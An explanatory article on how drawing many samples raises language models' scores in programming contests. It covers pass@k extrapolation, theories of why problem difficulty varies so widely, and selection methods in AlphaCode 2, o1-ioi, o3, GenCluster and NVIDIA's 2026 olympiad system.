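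Extrapolating from small numbers of samples can underestimate the share of problems that remain unsolved. Suppose that share is 0.8·k^(−0.5) + 0.1·k^(−0.05) after k samples. The first term is larger at small k, and the second is larger at large k. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at 1 and 100 samples predicts that 2.8% of problems will remain unsolved at 10,000 samples, but the formula gives 7.1%.

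Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution of p directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then calculate pass@k from it. They also use more of their samples on the problems that look hardest. With an average of one to 100 samples per problem, they forecast pass@k for up to about 1,000 samples and compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their method was at least as accurate as the alternatives. It also improved on the fitting procedure of Schaeffer and colleagues, which they found puts too much weight on very small values of p.

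The method is still subject to the limit on extrapolation described above. The analysis of where to spend samples implies that the most informative problems for predicting pass@k are those with p near 1/(2k). For a billion samples, those are problems where about one program in two billion is correct. An experiment with a million samples would almost always find no correct program for such a problem, so the forecast would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

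### Why difficulty might spread so widely

One possible explanation is how people design and choose problem sets. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to sets that produce neat curves. Contest organisers do want a range of difficulty. Codeforces rates problems from 800 to 3500, and each 400-point increase divides a contestant's odds of solving a problem by ten. If a model's odds followed the same scale, they would vary by a factor of more than five million across that range.

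If the number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length, as Davis expected, the range of p would be wider still. Suppose that each line of a program is right with probability q, given that the lines before it are right. A program of n lines is then right with probability p = q^n, so log p is proportional to n. If q is one half, a 20-line program has p of about one in a million, and every 3.3 extra lines make success ten times less likely. A problem set with solution lengths spread evenly up to 66 lines would have log p spread evenly over 20 powers of ten, as in the illustration.

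Nobody has shown that contest problems behave this way, and length can't be the only factor. A model can almost always write the lines that read the input, but it may be very unlikely to write the one line that contains the key idea. In one of DeepMind's tests, simplifying a problem's description raised the share of correct samples from 3.0% to 15.7%, although the program required was the same. Davis's argument is more plausible if n is the number of decisions a model has to get right, not the number of lines. The probabilities still multiply, so moderate differences in the number of decisions produce enormous differences in p.

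In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) offer another interpretation, based on information theory, in which a problem's difficulty is −log p. A problem with p of one in a million has a difficulty of about 20 bits, and each doubling of the number of samples overcomes one more bit. If coverage follows the formula fitted to the Monkeys data, difficulty has a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. They suggest that a problem may be hard in several hidden ways, with the worst of them determining its overall difficulty.

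In Davis's account, the difficulties of a problem's parts add up, whereas in this one only the largest matters. Making an easy part easier should therefore raise p in Davis's account but not in this one. The Gumbel distribution follows from the fitted formula by algebra, so it adds no evidence for hidden dimensions, and the formula fits some tasks badly. A direct test of the two accounts would be to change one part of a problem at a time and count the correct samples.

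## Did the pattern hold in later systems, and what replaced mass sampling?

Scores still rose with more samples in the later contest systems whose developers measured the effect, but the samples changed. In August 2026, an NVIDIA system outscored every human at the International Olympiad in Informatics with fewer than two thousand samples per problem, each including tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. AlphaCode had drawn up to a million samples per problem, each containing only a program.

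### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with the same overall design as AlphaCode, built on the Gemini Pro language model. The team fine-tuned several versions of Gemini Pro on about 15,000 contest problems and split the samples evenly among them for variety. The system wrote a million C++ programs per problem. About 5% passed the example tests, compared with 0.73% for AlphaCode's 41B model.

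AlphaCode 2 clusters the remaining programs and still selects by cluster size, keeping the ten largest clusters. A scoring model, another fine-tuned Gemini Pro, estimates each program's correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system submits the highest-scoring program from each cluster. The scoring model therefore only chooses among programs that gave the same outputs on the generated inputs, which helps if they differ in speed or on cases those inputs missed. The report does not include how many more problems this step solved.

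On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% and the original AlphaCode 25%. AlphaCode 2's solve rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, and it needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million. Those figures imply that its solve rate rose from 25% at about 100 samples to 43% at a million, or 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. AlphaCode's 41B model gained 4.9 points per tenfold increase on its validation set, so the better model solved more problems with a given number of samples without obviously gaining more from each tenfold increase. With so few problems, a moderate difference in that gain would be hard to detect. Google DeepMind also gives no end date for Gemini's training data, so some of the test problems may have been in it.

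### 10,000 samples per subtask

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for school students. Its six problems are worth 100 points each and are divided into subtasks, some with easier input limits. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. The scores below therefore include partial credit and are not solve rates.

In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics. It was a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts) to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 model-written inputs. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring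 function and the programs' results on public and model-written tests. The team tuned the weights of these components by simulating earlier olympiads.

The 50 submissions chosen for each problem scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The selection method gained 57 of the 206 points between random choice and the 10,000-submission score. As with AlphaCode, the system had written many good programs that it failed to submit.

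Rejecting programs that failed the example tests again produced much of the gain. On simulated Codeforces contests, it raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

### Moving the search inside a sample

OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without any such hand-built method. Its rating is 510 points above o1-ioi's, which means its odds of solving a given problem are about 19 times higher. After the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI also tested a later version of o3 on the problems. The company drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 with the most reasoning, for a score of 395.64.

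Reasoning can replace a great many samples because a model that samples independently cannot use the mistakes in one attempt to improve the next. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, and a model gets each one right one time in four. A complete program is then right about once in a million attempts. If the model could check each decision before making the next, it would need about four tries per decision, or forty in all. Few problems allow such clean checks, but a model that detects even some of its errors can avoid many failed programs. Reasoning models do this by trying an approach, checking for mistakes and changing course. o1 and o3 could also run code before giving an answer.

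El-Kishky and colleagues show one of o3's checks, in which the model wrote a slow brute-force program and compared its output with that of its fast solution on short random strings. In the Backspace problem described earlier, a similar program could try every combination of letters to replace with backspaces. It would take far too long on long strings but would be reliable on short ones.

Unlike filtering or clustering, a brute-force check supplies outputs that are probably correct for as many small inputs as the model tries. It cannot catch an error when both programs are based on the same misreading of the problem, or show that the fast program will meet the time limit on large inputs.

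"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" concludes that o3's learned techniques more than replaced the hand-built selection method. The scores support this for the system as a whole, but o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, and the paper does not measure how much the self-checks contributed. The o3 evaluation still drew 1,024 samples, and the comparison includes no o3 score from a smaller pool. The evidence that o3 could do without elaborate selection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could do without repeated sampling.

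### GenCluster and the choice of clusters

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, directly measured how sampling affects a reasoning model's performance. Their system, GenCluster, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 olympiad problems. With 50 submissions per problem, its score rose from 332.27 with 50 samples per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, which was enough for a gold medal. The gain averaged 57 points per tenfold increase in samples. The score without a submission limit rose faster, so the loss from imperfect selection grew with the number of samples, as it had for AlphaCode.

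GenCluster ranks its clusters by a tournament. Each cluster is represented by the program with the longest reasoning. gpt-oss-120b compares two representatives at a time and picks a winner. Each cluster plays ten matches against random opponents, and those with the most wins rank highest. The table compares this with other ways of choosing from 5,000 samples per subtask.

| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
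|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common among all samples | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Choosing at random from 5,000 samples did worse than running the tournament on only 50. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, much like the rule OpenAI used for o3, did worst of all. Yet the tournament gained 40 points when it used the program with the longest reasoning, rather than a random one, to represent each cluster. Reasoning length seems to be a useful guide within a cluster but a poor one across the whole pool, at least for this model.

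Ranking clusters by size, as AlphaCode did, worked no better than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of olympiad problems, for which models rarely write correct programs. Adding test inputs didn't fix this, because it made each cluster purer but also split the programs into more, smaller clusters.

The size rule may still have helped AlphaCode despite this result. DeepMind found that clustering raised the solve rate on AlphaCode's problems, many of which were easier. AlphaCode also clustered only programs that had passed the example tests, a filter that GenCluster's description doesn't include. The near-tie on only six olympiad problems could also hide a small benefit. The tournament's lead of almost 150 points is much harder to attribute to chance, but we can't infer much from it about how many more problems AlphaCode would have solved with a tournament.

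### The contests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's own entry at the 2025 olympiad scored 533.29, which would have placed it sixth among 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the company used several general-purpose models without contest-specific training and kept to the 50-submission limit. OpenAI did not disclose how many samples it drew.

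The methods used at that year's World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are only a little clearer. University teams had five hours for 12 problems, with no partial credit. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it used "no bespoke test-time harness", that the first answer was correct on 11 problems, and that the remaining problem took nine submissions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 produced the 11 answers and an experimental model selected them for submission. That suggests the experimental model chose among candidate answers, but OpenAI hasn't said how many there were. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access.

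Google's system solved 10 of the 12 problems. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) explain that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran tests, and then improved their programs using all the attempts. This is parallel sampling with shared results. Google did not publish the number of agents or attempts. These are the latest known AI results from the ICPC finals. ICPC scheduled the 2026 finals to open on 15 November.

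At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* quotes little about the method beyond a model "with a small harness to scale compute at test time". The system failed several times on two problems in the first two hours, then solved one after about three hours and the other later. The extra time helped, but OpenAI has not said whether the system used it for longer reasoning or more attempts.

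NVIDIA has published much more about its system for the 2026 informatics olympiad. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report a score of 535.4. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. The olympiad did not supervise the run, and the system used up to 760 GPUs.

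The system still relied on many parallel samples. In each of the first four rounds, a model called Ultra-CC wrote 200 solutions per problem, and the system submitted ten that differed from one another. It then added the judge's scores and some of the earlier programs to the prompt for the next round. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 solutions, and the system ranked them by running them on generated tests. The five rounds used 1,800 samples per problem in total. Five later runs with 200 samples in every round scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The live score falls inside that range, so it is not good evidence that the larger last round helped.

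### Samples, reasoning length and better models

Ficek and colleagues also tested their methods on the 2025 olympiad problems with two models, Nano-CC, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, and Ultra-CC, which uses 55 billion. The table gives average scores out of 600.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training, one sample per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After contest training, one sample | 291 | 304 |
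| After training, 200 samples, all submitted | 461 | 505 |
| After training, 200 samples, ten submitted | 361 | 344 |
| Five rounds with feedback, 50 submitted | 468 | 502 |

One sample from the trained model, Nano-CC, scored higher than the best of 200 samples from the original Nano model, which scored 272 points. Most of the improvement from training came from imitating the reasoning of a stronger model, and reinforcement learning added only 11 points. The trained model still benefited from more samples. Going from one sample to 200 added 170 points to its score and 142 to the original model's, or about 74 and 62 points per tenfold increase in samples.

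Selection lost much of this gain when the system could submit only ten programs. The later rounds recovered it, adding 108 points for Nano-CC and 158 for Ultra-CC. Those rounds added 800 samples and 40 submissions as well as feedback, so feedback alone accounts for only part of these increases. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only success or failure, Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving.

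Longer reasoning can also improve results, but how much depends on the model. Samadi and colleagues varied the maximum length of each sample while keeping 5,000 samples per subtask. gpt-oss-120b kept improving up to its limit of 120,000 tokens, but Qwen3-235B, another open-weight model, levelled off at about 48,000. A better model can also score higher with less reasoning. On the 2025 olympiad, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026, averaged 66.0% of the points with one sample per problem and about 86,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% with about 120,000.

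GLM-5.2 scores 396 points with a single sample. To match that, gpt-oss-120b would need around 650 samples per subtask, plus the tournament, based on linear interpolation between GenCluster's results. The two tests used different prompts and scoring software, so this is only a rough estimate of how many samples it takes to match a better model.

For the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA gave up some quality per sample to get more samples. It stored Ultra-CC's parameters at lower precision and changed other settings, which made generation 3.7 times faster but cut the single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, a loss of 40 points. In the table above, Ultra-CC gains about 87 points per tenfold increase in samples, so 3.7 times as many would add about 50. If every sample can be submitted and the loss stays at 40 points as the pool grows, the trade looks only slightly favourable, though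 the contest's time limit was another reason to want speed.

The drop from a million samples to 1,800 also overstates the reduction in computation. Ultra-CC's answers to the 2025 problems averaged about 84,000 tokens, so 1,800 of them total about 150 million tokens per problem. If AlphaCode's programs averaged 200 tokens, a million of them would total 200 million. AlphaCode's largest model used 41 billion parameters for each token and Ultra-CC uses 55 billion, so the two systems probably used similar amounts of computation on each problem.
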